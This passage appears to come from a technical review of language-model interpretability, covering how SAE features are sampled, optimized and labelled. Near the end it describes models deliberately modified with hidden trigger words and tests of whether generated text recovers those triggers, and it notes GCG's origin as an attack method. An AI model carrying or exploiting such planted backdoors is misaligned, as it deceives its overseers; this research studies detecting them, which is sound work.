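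The weak activations were often related to the description. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded strongly to mentions of the bridge and weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure responded weakly to assembly instructions about which holes to put parts through. The researchers offer several explanations. The model may use activation strength to represent its confidence, or how central an example is to the concept. The autoencoder may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or other features may interfere. The description may also be slightly wrong in ways that show only at lower activations.

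The researchers had picked these four features because their meanings were straightforward, so the result describes the best cases. The grades also measure only *specificity*, whether the concept is present when the feature is active. They don't measure *sensitivity*, whether the feature is active when the concept is present, which the researchers found harder to test. Still, this kind of grading would quickly show that the law and sport feature isn't specific to law, because about 833 of 1,000 randomly chosen activations would get a 0 for "law".

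Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, evaluated features without using descriptions of them. They divided each feature's activations into deciles, from weakest to strongest. A person or a language model then saw four passages from one decile and one passage that did not activate the feature, and had to find the intruder. The researchers themselves served as the human judges. On 56 features of a small language model, they found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest deciles, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy was lower in the weaker deciles but stayed well above chance, and for the most interpretable features it was above 75% even in those deciles.

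This task shows that passages in the same decile have something in common, but it could be something different in each decile. The law and sport feature would score very well, because four passages about sport are easy to tell from an unrelated one. A second task tests more directly whether the feature's meaning changes with strength. All five passages activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different decile. If the meaning stayed the same, the language model doing the task, Llama 3.1 70B, should have had to guess, and would have been right about 20% of the time. It was right 51% of the time when four passages came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, but only about 13% of the time with four weak passages and a strong intruder.

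The 51% shows that strong and weak activations often differ visibly. The asymmetry suggests that weak passages are more varied, so a strong passage among four weak ones doesn't obviously stand out. If features commonly had one clear theme at high activations and another at low ones, such as law and sport, a law passage among four sport passages would stand out as much as the reverse. In this model, then, a feature's theme appears to blur gradually at lower activations more often than it gives way to a second theme. The figures are averages over many features, however, so some features may still have a second theme.

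*From What to How* (2025) found that SAE features in CLIP with higher activations on their top five images tended to have clearer themes. Researchers who pick features for their striking top examples will therefore tend to pick unusually clear ones.

### SAE features on new data

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in the Gemma 2 models that distinguish questions the model can answer from questions it can't. Features that worked on one dataset worked inconsistently on others. Directions trained directly on the model's internal state worked better than SAE features on the original type of data, but their results on new data also varied a lot, so SAEs are not the only source of the problem.

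van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, evaluated the automated labels of the same features on four corpora: two collections of general text, Wikipedia and computer code. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that every corpus gave a feature the same score. Across four scoring methods and two models, the values ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Agreement was poor even between the two general collections, where specialized subject matter is an unlikely explanation.

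The corpus does not explain all of this. Agreement was no better when the researchers drew new examples from the same corpus, with values between −0.08 and 0.35. The wording of the labels also stayed similar while the scores changed. The study is therefore better evidence that the scores are noisy than that the features mean different things in different corpora. BERT's neurons are a clearer example of a theme changing with the data.

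### What the remedies cost

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. For language models, this mostly takes more computing time, but it also leaves fewer features to study. When van der Ben and colleagues required exactly ten activating examples, they lost 51% of the larger model's features. Their corpora had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each, so a larger search would have kept more features. For Network Dissection, people must outline the concepts in each new dataset, and researchers have mostly used collections that already had such labels.

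Using several datasets helps only if they differ in relevant ways. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Tigges and colleagues by proposing nonsense text, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, to test whether a description still holds in unfamiliar situations. The familiar images that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend are nearly the opposite, and give a better description of ordinary behaviour.

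Sampling by quantile covers the whole activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. For the law and sport feature, the ten top passages and about three of the other twenty would be about law, so the reader would see both themes. This takes thirty passages instead of ten, and for many features the weaker ones will be hard to interpret. It still takes far fewer passages than sampling at random from all inputs, because 94% of them don't activate this feature.

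The sample no longer shows how common each theme is. Thirteen of the thirty passages are about law, compared with one in six of all the passages that activate the feature. Under Gorton's method of sampling from equal intervals of activation, about half of the sample would be about law. To learn what the feature usually responds to, a researcher has to weight the examples by how common their activation levels are.

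Random controls need no new data, but they take up a lot of the annotators' time. In the BERT study, 62 of the 87 sets of sentences were controls.

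## Text written to activate a language-model feature

Searching several datasets instead of one still finds only existing text. With images, researchers can get past this limit by using gradient ascent to create new ones. For years, this approach was hard to apply to text, because text is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list and can't be changed by small amounts. The generated text also has to be readable, or people learn little from it.

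### Why gradient ascent fails on words

A pixel can change from green to red in tiny steps, each of them a valid colour. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that there is no such path from the word "green" to "red".

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Gradient ascent can adjust an embedding gradually, but it usually ends at one that belongs to no word. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.24 between their optimized embeddings and those of the nearest real words. When they substituted those words, the activations were lower than those produced by text found through a corpus search.

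They had more success using a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary for each position, which they gradually forced to put nearly all its weight on one word. In a small network trained on photo captions, this produced five-word sequences that activated neurons more than any sequence in the captions. For a neuron that helped predict the word "race", the best sequence from the captions was about horses. The optimized sequence, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", mentioned both horses and motorbikes but was not a sentence.

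The same method was unreliable on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler traced one failure to the word "hands", which would have activated the neuron most but had lost almost all its weight by the time the mixture of words narrowed. In another case, "for" activated a neuron strongly but the words with the most similar embeddings did not, so the gradient did little to guide the search toward "for".

### Swapping one token at a time

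Later methods keep the text made of real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), developed in 2023 for attacking language models, computes how the activation would respond to a little more of each vocabulary token at each position. If $g_{i,a}$ is that gradient for token $a$ at position $i$, swapping $a$ for $b$ should change the activation by roughly

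$$\Delta f \approx g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$$

The gradient gives a poor estimate of a swap's effect because it describes only small changes, and a swap is a large one. The program therefore tries many promising swaps and keeps the one that works best. If the program maximizes only activation, it produces gibberish.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty for unlikely text and called the result Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). For a text $t$ of $n$ tokens, with feature activation $f(t)$, it maximizes

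$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

where $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The average of $-\log p$ is the text's cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much readability counts, and since the best value differs between features, EPO uses eight values at once:

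1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens, one for each $\lambda$.
2. Use the gradient to list the 512 most promising tokens for every position in each text.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, and in each copy replace one token with a promising one.
4. Run all 256 copies through the model and keep the best for each $\lambda$.
5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one text, so that the search doesn't stay stuck.

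Two texts from the paper illustrate the trade-off. Both activate a neuron in the model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example". A nearly meaningless string ending in "example" has an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The first text scores higher only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.6.

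Thompson and colleagues compared the texts EPO produced for this neuron with the 64 passages that activated it most in a corpus of 500 million tokens. At a cross-entropy of 4, about average for ordinary text of this length, EPO's texts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher. EPO also found inputs that a corpus search would probably miss, including the misspelling "exmaple" and redundant phrases such as "ie for example". These inputs suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several separate phrases. But EPO's results varied greatly with the starting text. Over 60 runs, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run can badly underestimate how strongly a neuron can activate. Many unrelated texts also activated the neuron at levels below 5, which the optimized texts alone would not have revealed.

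EPO's advantage over real text shrank in a broader test on 350 random directions. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO's texts produced stronger activations than those found by searching 100 million tokens. When its texts had to be roughly as predictable as ordinary writing, text from the corpus produced slightly stronger activations.

### Activation against readability

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested token search on 205 SAE features from two language models. They chose the features by hand to vary in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to one token or a whole passage.

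They also tried two variants of EPO to keep it from getting stuck. EPO changes one token at a time, so it never reaches an important two-token word when changing either token alone makes the text worse. In one variant, GPT-4o rewrites the current candidates every 50 rounds. In the other, a second language model periodically replaces the text around the tokens that activate the feature most.

The researchers accepted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, and compared each method's most strongly activating text with the most strongly activating stored corpus example. On the 102 features from Gemma 2, EPO and its variants beat the corpus examples about 95 to 97% of the time. GCG did so 69% of the time, and for many features it produced no text within the cross-entropy limits. GPT-4o, given only a feature's label and its corpus examples, wrote readable text but beat the corpus examples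 only 17% of the time. The model's age may partly explain this, since Tigges and colleagues later got very strong activations from text written to a description.

These win rates depend on a loose standard of readability. Thompson and colleagues printed a text that begins "canine not running" and continues with stray brackets and punctuation. Its cross-entropy was 8.8, which is within the accepted range. The two papers used different models to measure cross-entropy, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but few people would call that text fluent. Graham and colleagues did find that cross-entropy matched human ratings of fluency very closely (a rank correlation of 0.94), which supports using cross-entropy to rank texts but doesn't show where the limit should be.

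They also report activations as multiples of the corpus maximum, with averages above 3 for EPO. I would put little weight on these multiples, because one corpus example reached 35 times the corpus maximum on the same scale, which should be impossible.

Two individual features are better evidence for the method. The corpus examples for one suggested that it responded to present-day celebrities, but EPO activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another feature's label misled GPT-4o, while EPO's texts pointed to the number "1".

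### Training a model to write the text

EPO searches from scratch for each feature. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* replaces the search with a model trained to write activating text, called a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM). The researchers made it from a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, and measured activations in the unchanged original. The study is the fullest direct comparison of generated and natural text so far.

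The MAEM receives a direction $v$ in the residual stream, the running internal state that each layer reads and adds to. It writes a text $x$, which the original model then processes. If $h_t(x)$ is the original model's internal state at token $t$, the score is

$$s(v,x) = \max_{t} \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

Only the best-matching token counts. For an SAE feature with direction $v$ and bias $b$, the activation before thresholding is

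$$\cos(v, h_t)\,\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert h_t\rVert + b$$

so raising the cosine raises the activation, as long as the size of the state doesn't shrink.

In the first of two training stages, the MAEM learned from 8 million pairs of a direction and a text. Half the directions were internal states paired with the text that had produced them, and the rest were SAE directions paired with their top corpus passages. The second stage was 300 steps of reinforcement learning. In each step, the MAEM wrote eight texts for each of 2,048 directions, and training made high-scoring texts more likely. The score covered only the last 16 tokens, with a small penalty for length. No person or judging model was involved, so the MAEM could train on directions that nobody had labelled.

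The basic test was to reproduce internal states from web pages that the MAEM had not trained on. The researchers first subtracted the average state, because all states share a large common part. Across 400 such states, one text from the MAEM had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the target state, and the best of 64 had 0.87, compared with 0.60 for the best passage from a corpus of 10 million tokens. The MAEM's texts were readable. An independent language model assigned them slightly higher probability than the original passages, and a judging model rated them at least as coherent in 67% of pairs.

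Token search did badly on this task. On 64 states, GCG and EPO both scored about 0.39, well below the corpus search, although they used 82 and 280 times as much computing time as the MAEM needed for 64 texts. The comparison is a little unfair to them because both had optimized the score without subtracting the average. Still, the contrast with ContextBench is large, probably in part because a single token can be enough to activate an SAE feature, whereas a whole internal state depends on all the preceding text.

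A text can have a high cosine with its target state but a different subject. For a state from an article about milk from different mothers, the MAEM produced a text about bacteria in different mothers' guts, which kept the sentence structure and had a cosine of 0.88. On Greek targets, a language classifier recognized only 36% of the MAEM's best texts as Greek, compared with 84% of the best corpus passages, though the classifier may have struggled with such short texts.

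The researchers had trained the MAEM only on English web pages and the directions of an English SAE. They compared it with corpus search on 21 collections of text in other languages, computer code and mathematics, and gave the search text of the same kind. The MAEM did better on 12 collections and worse on seven, and the other two were too close to call. It lost by the most on Lean and Isabelle, two languages for computer-checked proofs, where about a third of the target passages appeared word for word in the searched corpus.

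### Identifying steering vectors

The researchers also tried the MAEM on steering vectors, which it had never trained on. Each vector was built to push a model's output towards one concept. For 334 concepts, a judging model read eight texts for each vector and chose the concept from ten candidates. The judge was right 95.8% of the time with the MAEM's texts and 61.4% with the top passages from 10 million tokens. With only one MAEM text, it was right 93.7% of the time.

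These concepts suit the method best. Accuracy fell to 69.5% on 128 concepts from computer code and to 42.1% on 38 from mathematics, although the corpus search did worse on both. Correct examples can also mislead the judge. For a vector built from structured lists, all 64 of the MAEM's texts were lists, but the items were about politics, and the judge chose an answer based on the items.

A natural language autoencoder, which generates a description of an internal state instead of an example, scored 92.8% on the same 334 concepts, not significantly different from the MAEM's score. The experiment is therefore evidence that generated text works better than a small corpus, but not that examples work better than descriptions.

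### How large a corpus would do as well

Ten million tokens is a small corpus by current standards. Tigges and colleagues searched a thousand times as many. The researchers also measured how the cosine rose as they enlarged the corpus from 1.25 million to 10 million tokens, and found a nearly constant gain of 0.0251 per doubling. If that continued, going from 0.60 to 0.80 would take

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.60}{0.0251} \approx 8 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 10 \text{ million} \times 2^8 \approx 2.6 \text{ billion tokens}$$

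This mixes two sets of test states, because the gain comes from a different set of 486, on which every method scored lower. Using that set throughout gives a similar answer:

| Texts the MAEM writes | Its cosine | Doublings needed from 0.572 | Corpus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.759 | 7.5 | about 2 billion tokens |
| Best of 8 | 0.822 | 10.0 | about 10 billion tokens |
| Best of 64 | 0.850 | 11.1 | about 20 billion tokens |

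The trend covers only three doublings, and the researchers decline to extrapolate it. A slightly lower gain would change the answer a lot. At 0.020 per doubling, reaching 0.80 from 0.60 would take ten doublings, or 10 billion tokens. The gain also has to shrink eventually, because a cosine can't exceed 1.

Even so, the calculation suggests that a corpus of a few billion tokens, which many research groups could scan, might match a single text from the MAEM. At the reported speed of the 10-million-token scan, 2.6 billion tokens would take roughly 230 hours on one high-end processor. That is far too long for one direction, for which the MAEM writes 64 texts in about three seconds. But one scan serves every feature at once, so for somebody studying a whole SAE dictionary the two methods are much closer in computing time, even before counting the MAEM's training.

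### SAE features it activates and features it misses

The researchers then tested 512 features from an SAE that was not used in the training. They compared how strongly the MAEM's texts activated each feature with that feature's highest activation anywhere in the 10 million tokens.

| Texts written per feature | Activated the feature | Reached half the corpus peak | Exceeded the corpus peak |
|---|---|---|---|
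| 1 | 83% | 69% | 14% |
| 8 | 89% | 78% | 31% |
| 64 | 94% | 81% | 46% |

With eight texts, the corpus had the stronger example about two times in three, and a larger corpus would have had it more often. This is far from the 95% in ContextBench. EPO searched for each feature separately and could use much less natural text, while the MAEM has to generate text from the direction alone.

For 6.5% of the features, none of the 64 texts worked. A larger sample of about 2,000 features showed which ones cause trouble. Among the rarest tenth, the MAEM activated only 42% with eight texts. It managed 74% of the next tenth and between 91% and 98% of each of the others. The kind of feature mattered as well:

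| What the feature responds to | Features | Not activated by any of 8 texts |
|---|---|---|
| A position in a template | 167 | 38% |
| A copy of earlier text | 32 | 34% |
| Numbers | 55 | 27% |
| Lists and tables | 103 | 25% |
| Named people, places and things | 120 | 14% |
| Particular words | 818 | 5% |
| Topics | 191 | 2% |

Natural text supplied many examples for the failing features. The typical one was active 2,760 times in a scan of about 61 million tokens. The researchers suggest that the direction alone doesn't specify the structure in which such a feature becomes active. For example, a feature for the third item of a list needs a list with two earlier items, and the direction may not convey that.

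Another result supports this explanation. A different language model, given 16 corpus passages for each feature but no direction, wrote texts that activated 95% of features, compared with 89% for the MAEM. For the rarest quarter of features, the rates were 85% and 62%. Starting from natural exemplars was therefore the best way to write activating text for a rare feature.

Extra training on the failures made the results worse. One attempt fixed 26 features but broke 304 that had worked before. A reader can easily miss the failures, because the MAEM writes coherent text about something close to what the feature responds to. Only running the text through the original model shows that the feature stayed inactive.

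### Why the texts make worse labels

Texts that strongly activated a feature did not lead to good descriptions of it. The researchers had a language model describe each feature from 16 activating texts. A judging model then used the description to sort unseen corpus passages into those that activated the feature and those that didn't.

| Source of the 16 texts | Activating passages accepted | Other passages rejected | Average of the two |
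|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | 71% | 91% | 81% |
| MAEM | 38% | 99% | 68% |

The descriptions based on the MAEM's texts were accurate but too narrow. For one feature, the MAEM's four strongest texts all said roughly that an analysis had identified many known compounds, and the resulting description was about a recurring template for computational analyses. The corpus passages for the same feature covered disease genes, a cancer drug and newly found variants, and they led to a broader description about reporting research findings. The broader description scored 88%, compared with 62% for the narrower one.

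The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of variety, which they measured with the Vendi score. It compares every pair of texts for similarity in meaning and gives an effective number of different texts. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the $k \times k$ table of similarities divided by $k$, the score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The diversity score ranges from 1 for eight identical texts to 8 for eight completely unrelated ones. The MAEM's texts had a typical score of 2.2, and the top corpus passages 2.9. The new examples that a model wrote from corpus passages scored 3.4, but nobody tested labels made from these examples.

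The MAEM's texts vary little because the training objective rewards each text only for its own score. The objective has no term for diversity like the one Olah and colleagues used for images, so the MAEM does best by writing variations on whatever scores well.

Variety may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers chose the 16 most varied of the 64 texts instead of the 16 strongest, the average score rose only from 68% to 69%. Perhaps all 64 texts show only one aspect of the feature, in which case no selection would help. The corpus passages also gave the labelling model nearly twice as much text, about 1,020 tokens compared with 545, and the researchers did not test shorter corpus passages.

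Descriptions based on the MAEM's texts missed many more passages than those based on corpus text at every level of activation, including the highest. The MAEM's texts therefore left out much of what activates a feature most strongly, whereas the usual complaint about optimized inputs is that they show only the extreme of a feature's range.

The test favours the corpus examples, because the unseen passages came from the same kind of text. A description would have earned no credit for correctly covering unusual inputs. The reverse test, with generated texts as the unseen cases, has not been done. But this test is the right one for a label meant to predict what a feature does on ordinary text, and the corpus examples clearly did better on it.

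### What generated text finds that a corpus lacks

Testing individual tokens can sometimes expose a gap in the natural examples. A language model's fixed vocabulary makes gradient ascent awkward, but it also makes it possible to try every token. *From Input to Output* (2026) does this by placing each token in a few short templates. For one SAE feature, the word "the" dominated the 45 stored corpus examples. The scan found 22 other tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in those examples. Together with related forms in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, these tokens revealed a pattern of words about location. A longer list of natural examples might have shown the same pattern, since, as the paper notes about a similar case, a token missing from the stored examples may still appear in the corpus.

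A behaviour deliberately planted in a model is a stronger case, because it may link ideas that no ordinary text would put together. The MAEM's researchers made 48 small modifications to Qwen3.6-27B, each of which made it bring up an unrelated subject after a particular trigger. They then gave the MAEM the direction that each modification adds to the model's internal state. For the 32 modifications triggered by an ordinary word, 85% of the MAEM's texts named the planted subject. Only 2% of the top corpus passages did, and searching sixteen times as much text didn't help. These rates are upper bounds, because each direction could point either way and the researchers kept whichever sign gave the better result.

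The corpus came much closer to the MAEM at finding the trigger. Passages chosen for the direction that detects the trigger contained the trigger word 49% of the time, compared with 69% for the MAEM's texts. With an eighth of the text, the corpus figure was 38%. Trigger words are ordinary vocabulary, so a larger corpus contains more of them. When the trigger was a number, the MAEM never wrote the right one. Token search has a similar weakness. In ContextBench, EPO sometimes recovered a secret trigger of one token but never a longer one, because a partly correct phrase earned no reward.

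In the planted-subject experiment, the MAEM identified the subject from the direction it received, but its texts barely activated that direction. Their average best cosine with the directions that carried the planted subjects was 0.066, about what a corpus search achieves for a random direction (0.065) and less than the 0.088 of the corpus passages with the wrong subject. A researcher who ranked the candidates by activation would therefore have preferred the passages with the wrong subject. This complicates the case for generated examples, because their main advantage over descriptions is supposed to be that anyone can check them by running them through the model.

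## Which examples a labelling model should be shown

A language model labels a feature using only the evidence the researcher provides. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, labels based on generated text covered much less of what activates a feature than labels based on corpus text. Labels also depend on which corpus passages the researcher chooses and what other evidence accompanies them.

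### How automated labelling works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron was active and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the description, and they scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and true activations. They labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 this way. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

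The researchers noticed that many descriptions were too broad, so they asked GPT-4 to suggest possible counterexamples, measured each neuron's activation on them, and had GPT-4 revise the description based on the results. This raised the scores. Automated labelling therefore used synthetic probes as early as its first year, but later large-scale pipelines mostly left them out.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to SAE features:

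1. Run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and its SAE, and record when each feature is active.
2. For each feature, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate it.
3. Put markers around the activating tokens, and list their activations after the passage.
4. Ask a language model, in this case Llama 3.1 70B, for a short description of what the examples have in common.

They estimated that this would cost about 200 dollars per million features. The first step excludes some features. In an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, and about another 15% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active.

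The instructions in the last step also affect the result. They tell the labelling model to be concise, to ignore uninformative examples and not to list alternative interpretations. If a feature responds to two unrelated things, the model therefore has to describe only one of them or write something vague enough to cover both.

### Top, random and quantile samples

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the 40 passages for more than 500 features: taking those with the highest activations, a random sample of all activating passages, or a fixed number from each quantile of the activation range. To score a description, another language model used it to tell activating passages from others (detection) or to judge whether the right tokens were marked (fuzzing). A third score used a small model that measures how closely a description matches a passage in meaning. The table gives the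 median scores for each method.

| Passages shown to the labelling model | Fuzzing | Detection | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| From every quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (another feature's description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Top examples did worse on the first two scores and best on the third. All the differences are small compared with the variation between features. The middle half of the fuzzing scores for top examples, for instance, ran from 0.64 to 0.83. Showing 40 passages instead of 10 helped about as much as replacing top examples with a broader sample. A better writer would not have helped much, because the descriptions people wrote for 100 of the features got 0.75 and 0.74 on the first two scores.

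Random and quantile sampling gave nearly the same results, which is unsurprising. If each quantile contains the same number of passages, taking equally many from each gives roughly the same mix as a random sample. Quantile sampling mainly prevents some quantiles from being over-represented by chance.

Labels based on top examples involved a trade-off that the averages do not show. They were better for ruling out passages that did not activate the feature, but worse for identifying passages that did, especially those that activated it weakly. The test passages came equally from each tenth of the activation range, so this weakness affected the scores. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest activations would not have shown it.

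Labels based only on a feature's top examples are narrow because the labelling model describes whatever its examples share. Suppose a feature is active in 4,000 passages that all have property A, and the 40 with the strongest activations also have property B. The label "A and B" fits those 40 perfectly, and they contain no evidence that the feature can be active without B.

Given the top passages for one feature in the study, the labelling model described "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects, in settings from chemistry to computing. The broader sample also contained "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The description based on that sample mentioned these words and scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the first description.

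For a second feature, the top passages produced a better description than the broader sample did. They were plainly about food, often leftovers, and the description based on them scored 0.89. Given the broader sample, the labelling model wrote a rambling description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, little better than chance. Including weak activations helps when they are related to the strong ones, but can hide the pattern when they are not.

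### Describing what a feature does to the output

Some features are hard to describe from any set of passages. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words about reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple theme. The feature was active wherever such a word was likely to come next, which can happen in many kinds of sentence.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of giving the labelling model evidence about a feature's effects. The cheaper one needs no text at all. A language model's last step multiplies its internal state by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the researchers applied the same step directly to the feature's direction $v_f$:

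$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling the model applies just before this step. The largest entries in $w$ belong to the tokens the feature promotes and the smallest to those it suppresses, and the labelling model received the 50 tokens at each end. In the other method, the researchers measured the feature's effect by holding it at a high value while the model processed 32 random prompts. They then gave the labelling model the 20 tokens whose scores had risen most and the 20 whose scores had fallen most.

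Each description was tested in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge picked which of three sets of text the model had written with this feature turned up, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table shows the percentage of features whose descriptions passed each test, with the input test first in each pair.

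| Evidence for the description | Gemma 2 SAE features | Llama 3.1 SAE features | Llama 3.1 Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top passages | 57 / 49 | 30 / 72 | 86 / 37 |
| Promoted tokens, from the direction | 50 / 57 | 18 / 64 | 71 / 46 |
| Changed tokens, by experiment | 45 / 55 | 21 / 72 | 74 / 44 |
| All three together | 67 / 65 | 36 / 71 | 86 / 42 |

Top passages were the best single method on the input test. On the output test, they did worse than the other two methods for the Gemma features and the neurons, but not for the Llama SAE features. For Gemma, combining the evidence improved results on both tests by about 8 to 10 points over the best single method, so knowing what a feature does also helps to identify what activates it.

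In one case, the activating text was about competition in business and finance, and the promoted tokens were about war. Together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither kind of evidence would have revealed alone. The researchers compared descriptions from top passages and from promoted tokens for 100 features. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features, complementary for 23, and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 23, the promoted tokens gave a more general version of the same idea.

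Promoted tokens can also help find inputs that activate a feature when the corpus contains none. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried up to 1,600 synthetic prompts on each of 1,850 Gemma features with no recorded activations. Some prompts were written from the features' descriptions and the rest were assembled from their promoted tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of those from the MLP layers. In 73% of the successes, a single token placed right after the marker that opens a text was enough. Such an input is very unlike ordinary writing, so the result shows that these features can activate but reveals little about when they would in normal use.

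### An agent that tests several explanations

Top examples can also lead to labels that are too broad, as the OpenAI researchers noticed. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) describes this as a common fault of automatic descriptions of SAE features, along with the failure to allow for several meanings. This is consistent with the "buffer" result, because activating passages alone can't show where a category ends, so the labelling model may choose a label that is too narrow or too broad. More activating passages help when the label is too narrow, but correcting one that is too broad calls for inputs that fit the description and leave the feature inactive.

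Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent that looks for such inputs. GPT-5 reads a feature's top ten passages and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature, and the program measures the actual activation. GPT-5 then chooses among four responses:

- *Accept* the explanation if the activation is as strong as predicted.
- *Reject* it if repeated tests fail.
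- *Refine* it if the activation is only partly as expected.
- *Refute* the prediction if the result contradicts it, which means keeping the explanation for now and trying a different text.

At the end, GPT-5 combines the accepted explanations, so a feature with two meanings can keep both.

The researchers compared SAGE's descriptions with labels that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass for Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. They used ten features from each of four layers in three language models. Averaged over these twelve layers, text written from SAGE's descriptions activated the feature 59% of the time, compared with 30% for the single-pass labels. SAGE's descriptions also predicted activations on unseen text better, with an average score of 0.71 compared with 0.64. Both methods used the same top passages and the same labelling model, so the gain comes from SAGE's extra testing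 and reasoning.

The smaller gain may be more informative, because SAGE revises its descriptions until text written from them activates the feature, which is almost exactly what the first measure tests. The figures for individual layers are also rough, since there are only 120 features in total.

The extra tests exposed mistaken labels in individual cases. Neuronpedia labelled one feature as English negative contractions with "n't", but the feature stayed inactive when the agent tried "won't" and "don't". It responded to the end of "can't". Another label referred to land-based habitats, animals and planets, but the feature responded to the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. Natural passages containing "won't" would have exposed the first mistake equally well, but a list of top examples leaves them out.

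### Training a model to write labels that work

SAGE has to run a new series of tests for every feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of feedback to train a model that can then describe a feature in one pass. The model receives the feature's direction, as the MAEM in the previous section does, and reads no passages. The researchers add the direction to the model's internal state while it processes a fixed instruction.

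It first learned to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. For features it had not seen, it then wrote several candidate descriptions, and another language model wrote a set of texts $T(e)$ from each description $e$. The description's score was the highest activation $a(t)$ that any of these texts produced:

$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T(e)} a(t)$$

Training made the model more likely to produce the best-scoring description and less likely to produce a clearly worse one. Where possible, the researchers used the highest-scoring of the clearly worse candidates as the worse description, so that the model had to learn the difference between a description that works and one that only sounds right. They ran this training twice, with new candidates in the second round.

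After the imitation stage, one feature's description was "naval ships and their specifications". After the first round, it was shipbuilding and naval history, and after the second, it was the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and their cancellation or fate. The success rate of text written from these descriptions rose from 0% to 80% and then 100%.

The table averages results across six layers, two from each of three language models. The other two columns show results from the input and output tests of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

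| Source of the description | Written text activates the feature | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini | 27% | 57% | 59% |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 41% | 71% | 63% |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 68% | 62% |
| SAEExplainer | 49% | 74% | 67% |

SAEExplainer learned from the GPT-4o mini labels and scored far higher than they did. However, about three quarters of the gap in the first column closes when Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes Neuronpedia's labels. The gain in the last column is good evidence for the method, because the training never rewarded a description for predicting the feature's effects on output.

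He and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features. Neuronpedia's default label for the first was coding syntax related to web development. A sentence about an HTML template, written from that label, didn't activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's label named the programming language Dart and several parts of its libraries. Text written from this label produced an activation of 135.5, while the highest value stored on Neuronpedia was 80.6.

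GPT-5 labelled the second feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". The test sentence, about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report, contained several such verbs but did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer labelled the feature as film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence listing three invented titles, including *The Dog Hates Mondays*, produced an activation of 12.4, about four times the highest stored value.

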